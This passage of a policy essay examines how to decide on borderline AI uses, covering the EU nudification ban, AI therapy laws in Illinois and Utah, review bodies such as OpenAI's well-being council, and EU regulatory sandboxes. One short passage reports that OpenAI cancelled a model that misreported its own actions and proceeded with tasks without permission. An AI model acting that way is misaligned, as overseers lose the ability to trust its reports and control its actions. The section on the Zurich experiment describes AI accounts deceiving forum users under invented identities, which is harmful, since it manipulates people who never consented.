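- Who gains, who loses, and can the gainers compensate the losers?
- How expensive would it be to switch off?

For example, a small expected benefit may justify a trial with 50 volunteers who can leave at any time, but not one with a million people who can't leave.

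Other questions are better treated as bars, meaning that a "yes" rules out the use however much good it would do:

- Does it work by doing something to people that they have a right to refuse and have not agreed to?
- Could it kill or permanently injure people who have not accepted that risk, at a rate nobody can put a limit on?
- Could it cause serious harm that nobody would notice or be able to stop?
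- Does it put vulnerable people at serious risk mainly for the benefit of others?

This is stricter than van de Poel's framework, in which any condition can give way. Without bars, a large enough estimate of the benefits could justify almost anything, and that estimate often comes from the company that wants to launch.

Some refusals are temporary because a company can later add monitoring and an off switch, or collect enough evidence to put an upper bound on the rate of injury. But if a use works by wronging someone, no safeguard can make it acceptable without turning it into a different use.

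### Three decision rules that disagree

If pupils have a right to keep messages on a school account private, that right may bar the district's plan. Suppose the law allows the school to read the messages and nothing else bars the plan. The district also has a narrower option, in which the model reads only what pupils write to the school's own support chatbot, and the chatbot tells them at the start that the model will read it.

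Suppose finding one pupil in danger whom staff would otherwise have missed is worth 200 false alarms. The table gives invented results for one year, with net benefit measured in false alarms.

| Option | Pupils in danger found | Pupils wrongly flagged | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 100 | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| Read only the support chatbot | 80 | 200 | 15,800 |
| Do neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

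**Expected benefit** chooses the option with the highest net benefit, which is to read everything.

Under the criterion of **precaution**, assessors refuse a use that might cause serious or irreversible harm until there is good evidence that it will not. Pupils who know that the school reads everything might stop telling their friends when they feel desperate, and nobody has measured how often this would happen. Assessors who applied the criterion strictly would also refuse the narrower option, because the chatbot might draw some pupils away from counsellors.

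**Proportionality** is a test that many courts use when a measure restricts people's rights. A measure passes if it has a legitimate aim, helps to achieve it, could not be replaced by something less intrusive that works about as well, and brings a gain that justifies the remaining intrusion. Reading everything would find 20 more pupils, but it would also wrongly flag 1,800 more and expose everyone's private messages. An assessor using this test would probably choose the support chatbot.

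The expected-benefit calculation is less decisive than it looks because it leaves out privacy, which it can include only if someone gives privacy a number. Reading everything comes out ahead by the equivalent of 2,200 false alarms, or 0.044 for each of the 50,000 pupils. If having the school read a pupil's messages for a year is even a twentieth as bad as a false alarm, the total loss of privacy is equivalent to 2,500 false alarms, and the narrower option comes out ahead.

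A precautionary rule would refuse both options, which would leave in danger at least 80 pupils whom the district could have found, and some of them might die. Because refusing also risks serious harm, the rule would forbid every option if it applied to refusals as well. Precaution works better as a reason to start with the version that limits the feared harm and to measure that harm early. The district could try the support chatbot in a few randomly chosen schools and pause if fewer pupils there went to see a counsellor.

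Judging a use by its expected benefit works well when the main harms are measurable and reversible, and fall on the people who benefit. Precaution deserves more weight when a mistake could be catastrophic and permanent. For most borderline uses, proportionality seems the best starting point, because it requires the assessor to look for a less harmful version before choosing between launching and refusing. However, it does not settle how much intrusion a given gain can justify, so people who apply it honestly can still disagree.

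### Why no trial could justify a nudification app

The EU's ban on "nudification" apps is an example of a permanent refusal. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The amendment also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

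Trials are useful when people are unsure what a product will do or how often it will go wrong. But a nudification app harms people when it works as intended, and making it more accurate makes the images more convincing and the victim worse off. In the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, one of the members who led Parliament's work on the law, says the purpose of these apps is to humiliate, degrade and objectify people, overwhelmingly women.

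Researchers also could not run the trial ethically. They would be committing the abuse they wanted to measure unless the people in the photographs consented, and if those people did consent, the trial would be testing a different use, which the ban allows.

The ban allows related uses that do not wrong anyone in this way. It does not cover cartoons, nudes of people who do not exist, or images that reveal no intimate parts. It also allows medical imaging with the patient's consent and, in exceptional cases, imaging for diagnosis or treatment when the patient cannot consent.

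General-purpose image generators get a conditional rule instead. Their providers break the law if the system lacks adequate safeguards and such images are a foreseeable, reproducible result that requires no significant technical changes. Safeguards might include filters, training the model to refuse, and ways to report abuse. This part of the law matters because users of the chatbot Grok made large numbers of such images in early 2026, including of children, as Köver reports in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026). Tests are useful for general-purpose systems because they can show whether the safeguards work.

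When the ban began to apply, it was not yet clear how good the safeguards had to be. Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* criticised earlier proposals for giving too little detail. Under the final text, safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The Commission was still consulting on draft guidelines when the ban took effect, with a deadline of 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

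Open models are a harder case because their developers cannot stop someone from removing the safeguards. AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued that developers who take reasonable precautions should not be liable for other people's misuse. The law partly accommodates this view because, as Köver explains, someone who removes the safeguards from an open model becomes responsible for the modified system.

The case for refusing in advance is stronger because later remedies have worked badly. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. Only eight had sexualised images online at the time, while others appeared on pages that placed a link to a nudification tool beside their biography. Shultz and colleagues criticise the existing rules for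 applying only after the harm and for relying on victims to find and report the material.

The ban will also be hard to enforce. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, a day after the ban took effect, that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. That is too soon to judge the ban, but refusing a use does not make it disappear. The sites' continued availability is a reason to pursue them and the companies that host them, but it does not make the apps acceptable.

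### Illinois and Utah on AI therapy

AI therapy is harder to decide. In 2025, the US state of Illinois banned it, while Utah allowed mental-health chatbots under certain rules. The table compares the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* with the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025).

| Point | Illinois | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy by chatbot | Only a licensed professional may provide therapy, and may not let AI communicate therapeutically with clients | The law does not forbid it, but sets rules for suppliers |
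| Consent and disclosure | Clients must agree in writing before AI helps with a recorded or transcribed session | The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before first use, after a week's absence and whenever a user asks |
| Data and advertising | Therapists' records and clients' communications are confidential | Suppliers may not sell what users type or use it to target advertisements |
| Highest fine per violation | $10,000 | $2,500 |

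Illinois bans AI therapy but lets therapists use AI for work such as scheduling, billing and keeping notes. The ban exempts religious counselling, peer support by people with experience of mental illness or addiction, and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. Nevada passed a similar ban in 2025, according to the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board.

The best argument for Illinois's ban is that the evidence is weakest for the people most at risk. The Therabot trial screened these people out, but a product on open sale would attract some of them. They may be unable to recognise bad advice, and regulators can't revoke a chatbot's licence for giving it, because it has none. A ban is also simpler to enforce than a quality standard, and the legislature can lift it when there is better evidence. People may lose little from the ban if they can still talk to general chatbots,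 since one trial found no significant advantage for a specialised therapy chatbot over ChatGPT.

However, if general chatbots are exempt from the ban because they do not claim to offer therapy, Illinois removes products designed and tested for therapy and leaves people confiding in ones that were not. The law may cover general chatbots too, because it defines therapy as including any service provided to "improve" someone's mental health. It clearly bars a therapist from letting a chatbot talk to clients about their problems, even if the therapist reads every message, and it has no explicit exception for research. This makes it harder to collect the evidence that could justify lifting the ban.

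The strongest argument for Utah's approach is that many people will use chatbots for support regardless of the law, and some of them have no therapist. Utah's rules address some likely harms, such as suppliers selling users' secrets or users mistaking a machine for a person. They also apply to any chatbot that converses like a therapist if a reasonable person would believe it can help with a mental health condition, so a supplier cannot escape them just by avoiding the word "therapy".

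Utah also gives suppliers a legal defence against accusations of misconduct, such as practising without a licence, if they have filed a safety policy with the state and followed it. The policy must describe how the supplier involves licensed therapists, responds to emergencies and tests the chatbot before launch. The tests are meant to ensure that the chatbot poses "no greater risk" than therapy with a licensed professional.

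That standard is demanding as written, but a supplier could hardly prove that it had met it. Suppose that therapy seriously harms one client in 1,000. By the rule of three, the supplier would need about 3,000 users with no serious harm to show that its chatbot's rate was lower. Only 106 people received the chatbot in Therabot's trial. The law also does not require the state to check the test results before launch. The defence therefore depends on having and following good procedures rather than on showing that the chatbot is safe.

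Illinois's rule is better for people in crisis, and Utah's is better for people with milder problems. An intermediate rule would let people with mild or moderate symptoms use a tested chatbot while a clinician monitored the conversations, and would send anyone in danger to a human. Utah allows this arrangement but does not require it, while Illinois forbids it.

### Do these criteria favour the status quo?

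One objection to all these criteria is that they require evidence about the new use but not about what people already do. For example, nobody had to prove that waiting six months for a therapist was safe. Van de Poel cites the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that trying to prevent risks often makes a society less able to deal with unexpected ones. Refusing a use also prevents people from learning whether it works.

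It is fair to object to criteria that count only the harms of allowing a use. Assessors should ask the same questions about refusing it: who would be harmed, could they avoid the harm, and is it reversible? For example, someone in Illinois who cannot find a therapist cannot opt out of the state's ban on AI therapy. An assessor can also imagine that the product already exists and ask whether anyone would want to withdraw it. If not, the reluctance to launch it may be little more than a preference for the familiar.

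Existing practice deserves some advantage, though not an unlimited one, because people know more about how it fails and often have ways to cope. Anyone who refuses a use for lack of evidence should state what evidence would change the decision. They should also set a review date, because a temporary refusal can easily become permanent without one.

### "It is only an experiment"

The opposite worry is that companies will call a launch an experiment to excuse harm that people would not otherwise accept. In Van de Poel's framework, calling a launch an experiment adds duties, though his broad definition may seem to help these companies because it makes almost every new technology an experiment on society. He quotes a European expert group that worried about citizens being enrolled, without any say, in "experiments which are not called by name".

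Hansson's distinction also applies here. An experiment that aims to produce knowledge needs a yes-or-no question and a way to answer it. If no result would make a company withdraw its product, the trial is just a product launch. Before a trial starts, the people in charge should write down what they want to learn, what result would make them stop, when the trial ends and who is responsible for it.

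A real research question does not justify experimenting on people without their consent. The persuasion experiment on the debating forum had a real question, but its participants did not know about the experiment. The Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, made consent essential even when the research might benefit society.

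## Review bodies: who is asked, when, and with what power

People who want to launch a product or run a study are badly placed to apply these criteria impartially, because they usually want the project to go ahead. Many organisations therefore ask a review body for its opinion. OpenAI had a council of well-being experts when it planned to let ChatGPT write erotica. The University of Zurich had an ethics committee when its researchers wanted to test AI persuasion on an online forum, and Utah had a medical licensing board when it let an AI system renew prescriptions. All three raised serious concerns, but none had the power to stop the project.

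### What makes a review count

Whether a review changes anything depends mainly on who appoints the reviewers, when they are consulted, what they see, whether their view is binding, and whether the public learns of it.

A company that appoints its own reviewers can choose people likely to agree with it and can decline to reappoint those who don't. Choosing people with a range of views can also cause problems. In March 2019, Google announced an eight-member council to advise it on the ethics of AI. Thousands of employees objected to one member, the president of a conservative think tank, because of her record on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council just over a week after announcing it, before it had reviewed anything.

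Choosing when to consult reviewers is a small version of the Collingridge dilemma. Once a company has announced a launch date, reviewers can do little except delay the launch or embarrass the company, but if they see the plan too early, there may be no test results to judge. The simplest solution is to consult them twice, once when the use has been precisely described and again when the results are in.

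Reviewers also need to see the failures found in testing. If a company shows them only a slide presentation, they can judge only what it chose to include. They should be able to read the test results and question the staff who ran the tests.

Some review bodies can forbid a project. Under US federal rules on research with human subjects, for example, a university may not allow a covered study that its review board has refused to approve. Company councils usually only advise. This is defensible because the company is legally responsible for its product, and reviewers with a veto may refuse too much, since people will blame them for harms they allowed but rarely for benefits they blocked. But a company can ignore private advice with almost no consequences.

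Publishing the advice makes it harder to ignore, as happened at Axon, a maker of Tasers and police body cameras. Axon set up an ethics board in 2018. A year later, the board publicly recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022, the board voted 8 to 4 against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive nevertheless announced a plan to develop such drones for schools. Nine board members resigned publicly, which led the company to pause the project but left them unable to review Axon's later products.

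### ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI introduced its council on 14 October 2025 in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*. Its eight members came from fields such as psychiatry, child development and human-computer interaction, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*. Their job was to advise OpenAI, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI did not give the council a veto, writing that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make".

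Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, says the announcement surprised Altman's staff. OpenAI may have discussed the product with the council before then, but it had now publicly committed to it, with a launch planned for December.

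In January 2026, according to the Journal, OpenAI briefed the council on the plan, and the members unanimously objected. They argued that AI-written erotica could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to get access. One member, referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead.

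By then, OpenAI had delayed the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In early March, it postponed the launch again, and later that month the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely. Android Authority says OpenAI confirmed this to the newspaper. The table separates OpenAI's own explanations from what the two newspapers reported. It draws on The Decoder, Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* and The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

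| Matter | What OpenAI said | What the newspapers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in early March | Other work was a higher priority for more users, though internal concerns and technical problems also played a part | The council had objected, and some staff feared compulsive use and increasingly extreme content |
| Indefinite hold in late March | It wanted long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding | Some investors saw little to gain, and models trained on sexual material also described illegal acts that were hard to filter out |
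| Age check | It performed as well as others in the industry, and no such system is foolproof | At one point it took about 12% of minors for adults |

The plan stayed on hold. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that adult mode still had no launch date, and there was no sign of one by early December.

The council probably added to the pressure on OpenAI to hold the feature, but it is impossible to say whether OpenAI would have launched it without the council's objection. OpenAI's stated reason for the hold closely matches the council's worry about emotional dependence. But OpenAI kept working on the feature for about two months after the council objected, and dropped it only when investors and staff were also unhappy. OpenAI did not publish the objection, which became public because someone told a newspaper about it.

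OpenAI's best argument for adult mode was that it should "treat adult users like adults". Erotica is legal and popular, and The Next Web notes that smaller companies under less scrutiny already sell AI versions of it. An adult who cannot get it from ChatGPT may therefore use a service with weaker safeguards. The council's best reply is that ChatGPT is different because so many people already confide in it. Unlike a novel, it can respond to a lonely user, and unlike a small erotica site, it may have details about the user's marriage from earlier conversations. Better engineering might keep minors out, but even a perfect age check would not protect an adult who became dependent.

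### How many minors would pass the age check?

According to the Journal's figures, about 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week. If the age check takes 12% of them for adults, it lets through

100 million × 0.12 = 12 million.

This is the number of minors who could open adult mode, not all of whom would try. The error rate may also have fallen since. The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, gives a rate of about 10%. If that also refers to minors mistaken for adults, the number would be 10 million.

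A stricter age check would keep out more minors but also block more adults. OpenAI's system relied on predicting people's ages rather than on identity documents. A system like this scores how adult each user seems, and the company sets the score needed to get in. Some 17-year-olds seem older than some 30-year-olds, so no cut-off separates minors from adults perfectly.

A simple model shows how steep the tradeoff can be. Suppose that minors' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that adults' scores follow the same curve with a mean of 2.35. If the cut-off is *t*, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, then

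share of minors let in = 1 − Φ(*t*)

share of adults blocked = Φ(*t* − 2.35).

A cut-off of 1.18 lets in 12% of minors and blocks 12% of adults. The table shows how higher cut-offs affect 100 million minors and 700 million adults. The number of adults is invented.

| Cut-off | Minors let in | Adults blocked | Extra adults blocked for each extra minor kept out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.18 | 12 million (12%) | 84 million (12%) | – |
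| 1.64 | 5 million (5%) | 168 million (24%) | 12 |
| 2.33 | 1 million (1%) | 343 million (49%) | 44 |
| 3.09 | 100,000 (0.1%) | 539 million (77%) | 218 |

The real curves surely differ from these, but wherever the two groups overlap, a stricter cut-off will block more adults. In this model, keeping out the last few minors is also the step that blocks by far the most additional adults. Only a predictor that moves the curves further apart can reduce both kinds of error at once.

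Adults whom the system wrongly blocks could prove their age with an identity document. This makes a strict cut-off much more acceptable, but millions of people would have to hand over their documents to use an erotic chatbot, and a leak could be very embarrassing for them. Neither measure stops a teenager from using a parent's account.

A review body should also ask which group an error rate is a percentage of. At the loosest cut-off in the table, the system lets in 616 million adults and 12 million minors. A company could truthfully report that "98% of users with access are adults", and a council that saw only that figure might approve the check.

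### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members, people post an opinion, invite others to argue them out of it, and award a "delta" to anyone who succeeds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 comments there from accounts run by language models and counted the deltas those comments received.

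The researchers did not ask the forum's members for consent, and some accounts used invented identities, such as a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, the researchers first used another model to guess the age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics of the person they were replying to from that person's earlier posts, so that they could tailor the reply. In one prompt, they told the model that the users had given informed consent.

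The ethics committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the project in April 2024, months before it began. According to the university, the committee warned that it would be exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers went ahead without telling the participants, and broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments.

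The researchers could do this because the committee's assessments were only recommendations and the university left them responsible for the project. Swiss law requires binding approval from an ethics committee for research on diseases and the human body, but that requirement apparently did not cover a study of persuasion.

According to the forum's moderators, the researchers originally proposed arguments based on general values, then switched to personalised ones without going back to the committee. If so, the committee never assessed one of the most intrusive parts of the study. Approval should cover only the version the reviewers saw, and researchers should resubmit a project if they change it substantially.

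The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had finished. The moderators complained to the university, and made the matter public in late April. The parties responded as follows:

- **The researchers** apologised for breaking the forum's rule but defended the study. They said that they had checked every comment for harmful content before posting it, that asking for consent would have made the study unfeasible, and that its benefits outweighed its risks.
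- **The university** gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It told the moderators that the risks had been minimal and that blocking publication would be out of proportion to the value of the findings. After the public outcry, it said that the researchers had decided not to publish, and that the committee would review such studies more strictly and contact online communities beforehand.
- **Reddit** banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong, and said the company would make formal legal demands.

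The researchers' best argument is that propagandists can already do this in secret, and that people who know they are in an experiment may react differently. They reported in a draft paper that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones, a useful finding if correct. However, they could have learned a good deal about AI persuasion in less intrusive ways. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of posts from the same forum without posting anything there. The researchers should have run such a test first, even though it cannot show whether the people who wrote the posts would have changed their minds.

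The researchers could also have asked the moderators in advance. The moderators could not consent on behalf of each member, but they could have put the idea to the forum or insisted on a general notice that a study might take place in the coming months. Such a notice would have let members stay away, and it would not have revealed which accounts were AI. The moderators might well have refused, but that risk does not justify leaving them out, because the forum's members would bear the harm.

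### The Utah Medical Licensing Board

The Utah Medical Licensing Board advises the state on licensing doctors, but the state did not consult it before approving Doctronic's prescription pilot. In a letter dated 20 April 2026, the board wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion, and for people with medical backgrounds to review every such proposal before launch. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed: eight doctors and three physician assistants.

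The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day. It pointed out that the board's role was advisory, and said that several medical professionals had rigorously reviewed the pilot before launch and suggested many changes, and that the state had adopted a large number of them. A doctor was still approving every renewal, so the state would not suspend the pilot. The department invited the board to review the data as it came in and to comment on future proposals.

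It also objected that the board's members had written their letter outside an open meeting, where a public body is supposed to deliberate. The board corrected this on 21 May by voting unanimously to ratify the letter, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). Two of the members present had not signed it.

The board's best argument is that people who handle renewals for a living know how they go wrong, and that their advice is most useful before patients rely on the system. For example, the board could have questioned particular drugs on the list before anyone received them. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the board's chair, Alan Smith, told the March meeting he was afraid nothing would happen "until we have some deaths".

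The state's best argument is that suspending the pilot at that stage would have prevented little harm, because a doctor could still stop any unsafe renewal. Suspension would also have stopped the state from collecting the data it needed to judge the later stages. The board's obvious interest in the result is another good reason not to give it a veto, though the department did not argue this. Most of the board's members are licensed clinicians, and the pilot tests whether a task reserved for licensed clinicians really needs them.

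But it is not a good reason to leave the board uninformed. The department told KUER that the law did not require it to consult the board, which shows only that it was allowed not to. Consulting the board would have taken perhaps one meeting and left the final decision with the state. The earlier review by other medical professionals is also hard to assess, because the state did not say what they concluded overall, and reviewers can suggest improvements to a plan they still think is a bad idea.

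So the board had the better case on consultation and the state on suspension, provided that the doctors' checks and the data were both good, which critics doubted. Daniel Aaron, a University of Utah law professor who also has a medical degree, told KUER that the data collection was flawed and that the state should suspend and redesign the pilot. In a letter to the board on 25 June, the American College of Physicians (2026) warned of automation bias among clinicians, which would weaken the main safeguard the state was relying on.

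The College, which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and medical students, was less opposed to the pilot than the board had been and did not ask for the existing stage to stop. It urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until there was clear, independently validated evidence of safety. It argued that agreement between the AI and doctors was not enough, and evaluators should also look for clinically important problems that the AI missed and for worse results among historically underserved patients. This demand is more useful than immediate suspension because it specifies which step needs a decision and what evidence would justify that step.

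### What the board's objection changed

The board did not get the suspension it wanted, but the pilot did change. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides that the state's AI office prepared for the board, lists third-party validation of the reported data, stronger requirements for health records, clearer terms on liability and the removal of one drug. The office's director, Zach Boyd, had told the May meeting about changes made since the board raised its concerns. Some of these changes might have happened anyway, but the board seems to have had more influence after its public protest than before.

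Doctors' role in the process remained unclear. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report from July, says that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the programme. The office's slides list several doctors in a separate advisory group. Consulting doctors is better than leaving them out, but the decision still rests with people who may not recognise a clinical problem unless an adviser insists there is one.

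At its May meeting, the board had also voted to meet jointly with the AI office. They met on 18 June and discussed whether to set up a working group or a peer review committee, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). They did not decide whether it should sit under the board or include other professions, but a state official asked for the names of people interested in working with the office. One member, James Sutton, complained that the focus had started as "how do we do this" rather than "should we do this".

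A working group would at least help with the volume. In its slides, the office asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals. The board had three more meetings scheduled for 2026, so it would have had to cover about 13 proposals at each. The May meeting lasted 3 hours and 21 minutes. At that length, even with no other business, the board would have had about 15 minutes per proposal, which is too little to assess a medical AI properly.

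The dispute spread beyond Utah. In July, 11 organisations asked the Federation of State Medical Boards to press its members to oppose AI renewals until further review (Public Citizen, *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards*, 2026). In December, *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* (Landi, 2026) reported that the federation was recommending tighter oversight of AI tools that deliver medical services. Its recommendations have an effect only if state boards adopt them.

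### How often do reviewers stop a project?

There is no good estimate for AI products, because companies rarely publish what their reviewers said. Newspapers mostly report cases that ended in a dispute, so their coverage can't provide a rate either.

Research ethics committees offer a rough comparison. They seldom refuse a study and more often ask for changes. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which looks at the wider social effects of AI research, has unusual leverage because researchers cannot receive certain grants until they complete it. It handled 41 proposals in its first year, and 58% of the researchers surveyed said it had influenced the design of their project. This is encouraging, but the influence is self-reported, and a design change does not necessarily prevent harm.

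A company's own staff can sometimes stop a launch. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that OpenAI called off a model planned for October 2026 because it was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI had test results about its own product, whereas the well-being council was mostly warning about harms that would take months to appear. Companies probably find it easier to act on a measured failure than on a prediction, even a well-founded one.

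Outside groups can publish whatever they find, but they often can't test a product until it launches. Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested ChatGPT for Teens and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). If OpenAI had given the group earlier access, the company could have fixed some of the problems before teenagers encountered them.

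Even a known refusal rate would be hard to interpret. A body that refuses 1% of proposals may be approving almost anything, or it may be so strict that people drop their bad ideas before submitting them. Counting how many proposals changed substantially during review, and how often the organisation overruled its reviewers, would be more informative. An organisation could also plant a serious flaw in a proposal and see whether the reviewers notice it.

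If a company will not accept a veto, a reasonable compromise is to let a majority of the reviewers pause a launch until the company has published their objection and its reply. The company would keep the final decision. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to explain in January why it thought the council was wrong about emotional dependence. The public instead learned about the disagreement from a newspaper in March.

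## Regulatory sandboxes: what they permit and what they have shown

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator can watch a product in development or in use, whereas a review body usually judges a written plan. The term comes from computing, where a sandbox is a closed-off part of a system in which a program can run without damaging anything else. The comparison somewhat understates the risk, because a regulatory sandbox may include real patients or customers, who can be harmed.

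### Three things called a sandbox

People use the word "sandbox" for at least three arrangements. In a *waiver sandbox*, the regulator suspends particular rules for a company, as Utah does in its agreements with AI companies. In a *compliance sandbox*, the rules still apply, and the regulator helps the company work out how to meet them. This is the main purpose of the sandboxes under the EU's AI Act. A *technical test environment* supplies data, computing power or expert testers, and may not involve a regulator's judgement. In 2025, for example, Singapore's government-backed AI Verify Foundation paired 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies.

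| | Waiver | Help with compliance | Technical testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company gains | Permission to do something otherwise illegal | Advice from the regulator, and sometimes protection from fines | Data, tools and expertise |
| Company risks | The waiver ends and the law has not changed | Delay, staff time and exposure of trade secrets | Paying for tests that no regulator accepts |
| Public gains | A new service, and evidence on whether the rule is needed | Products whose makers fixed problems early | Faults found before anyone relies on the product |
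| Public risks | Losing the protection the rule gave | A regulator that grows too close to the company | Mistaking a good test result for proof of safety |

A single programme can combine these, so an assessor should check which rules, if any, the regulator has suspended. Waivers need the strongest justification, because legislators presumably made the rules to protect somebody, while a technical test with no real users needs very little.

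### How an EU sandbox works

The European Union's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* requires every member state to set up at least one national sandbox or take part in an existing one that covers it equally well. The articles that follow it contain the rest of the rules.

Providers and prospective providers of AI systems can apply to sandboxes, and deployers can join an application as partners. The European Union's *Article 58* requires fair and transparent selection criteria, a decision within three months, and free access for small companies, apart from exceptional costs. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* adds that the European Commission's draft of the detailed rules would admit only systems not yet on the market. Many borderline uses begin as new features of existing chatbots, which this restriction could exclude.

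The company and the authority then agree on a plan, which in the Commission's draft covers the trial's objectives, timetable, methods and safeguards. The authority advises on risks and legal requirements, and it can suspend the testing, permanently if necessary, when nobody can find an effective way to reduce a significant risk.

When a sandbox trial ends, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did, what happened and what both sides learned. The company can use the report as evidence that its product complies with the Act, and the bodies that check products must take it "positively into account". The report becomes public only if the company and the authority both agree, so a hospital considering the product may never learn that the trial went badly. Authorities must also publish annual reports, or summaries of them, covering incidents and lessons learned, but these may be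 too general to warn the hospital about a particular product.

A company that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot receive an administrative fine for breaking the AI Act. The same applies to other laws if the authorities responsible for them helped supervise the trial and gave guidance. But the company remains liable for any damage to other people. The Regulatory Review reports criticism that this liability may deter companies from taking part. It probably does deter some, but without it, people injured in a trial would have to bear the losses themselves. Waiving fines while keeping liability is sensible, because a fine for breaking an unclear rule seems harsh when the company came to the regulator to have it clarified, but someone who loses a job or their health has lost just as much even if the rule was unclear.

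One part of the scheme, Article 59, does relax a rule. It lets companies in a sandbox develop certain systems in the public interest, such as ones that detect disease, by reusing personal data collected for another purpose. They can do this only if anonymised or synthetic data would not be good enough. They must keep the data in an isolated environment, must not let the processing affect decisions about the people concerned, and must delete the data afterwards.

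The EU's sandbox scheme gives most help to products that the law already regulates heavily, so it is not very attractive for many borderline uses. The Act's high-risk duties do not start until December 2027, and until then the scheme has little to protect companies from. The provider of a chatbot that writes erotica for adults may never have many specific duties under the Act, and can launch it without asking for approval.

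### Testing on real people outside a sandbox

Companies can also test high-risk systems in real conditions without joining a sandbox. The European Union's *Article 60* sets the conditions, which include the following:

- The company submits a testing plan, and the market surveillance authority approves it.
- The test lasts no longer than six months, with one possible extension of six more.
- People take part only with informed consent, and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason.
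- Qualified staff oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's output.
- The company reports serious incidents and then fixes the problem, or suspends or ends the test.

Under Article 61, the company must tell participants what the test is for, how long it will last and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. In law enforcement, a test can go ahead without participants' consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, provided the test does not harm them. The company is liable for damage in these tests too.

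These conditions are close to van de Poel's and much stricter than what the Zurich researchers did on Reddit, but two of them are weaker than they look. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules this out, so a dangerous test could go ahead because an overworked authority had not read the application. The condition about reversal suits a system that scores job applicants, because an employer can discard the score. It makes much less sense for a system that talks to people, because nobody can reverse a chatbot's reply to someone in despair or make a voter forget a persuasive argument.

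The AI Act as adopted (European Union, 2024) also lets authorities relax the time limit for sandbox trials and the requirement to protect people who are vulnerable because of their age or disability. A longer trial may help find harms that develop slowly. It is harder to see why a regulator's supervision should replace protection for children, and an authority that allows this should at least record what it is relying on instead.

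### Few sandboxes have opened

EU member states had until August 2026 to open their sandboxes. In July, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. According to The Regulatory Review, only one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox in May 2026. It is unclear how many have opened since.

Spain started early. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, Marcelin's briefing for the European Parliament, reports that Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, and that in December the Spanish authority published guidelines based on the experience. As of August 2025, five other countries were setting up sandboxes and 16 had not announced any plans, according to the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern. *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) identifies three difficulties for national authorities: building up enough expertise, coordinating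 with one another, and offering something that companies want.

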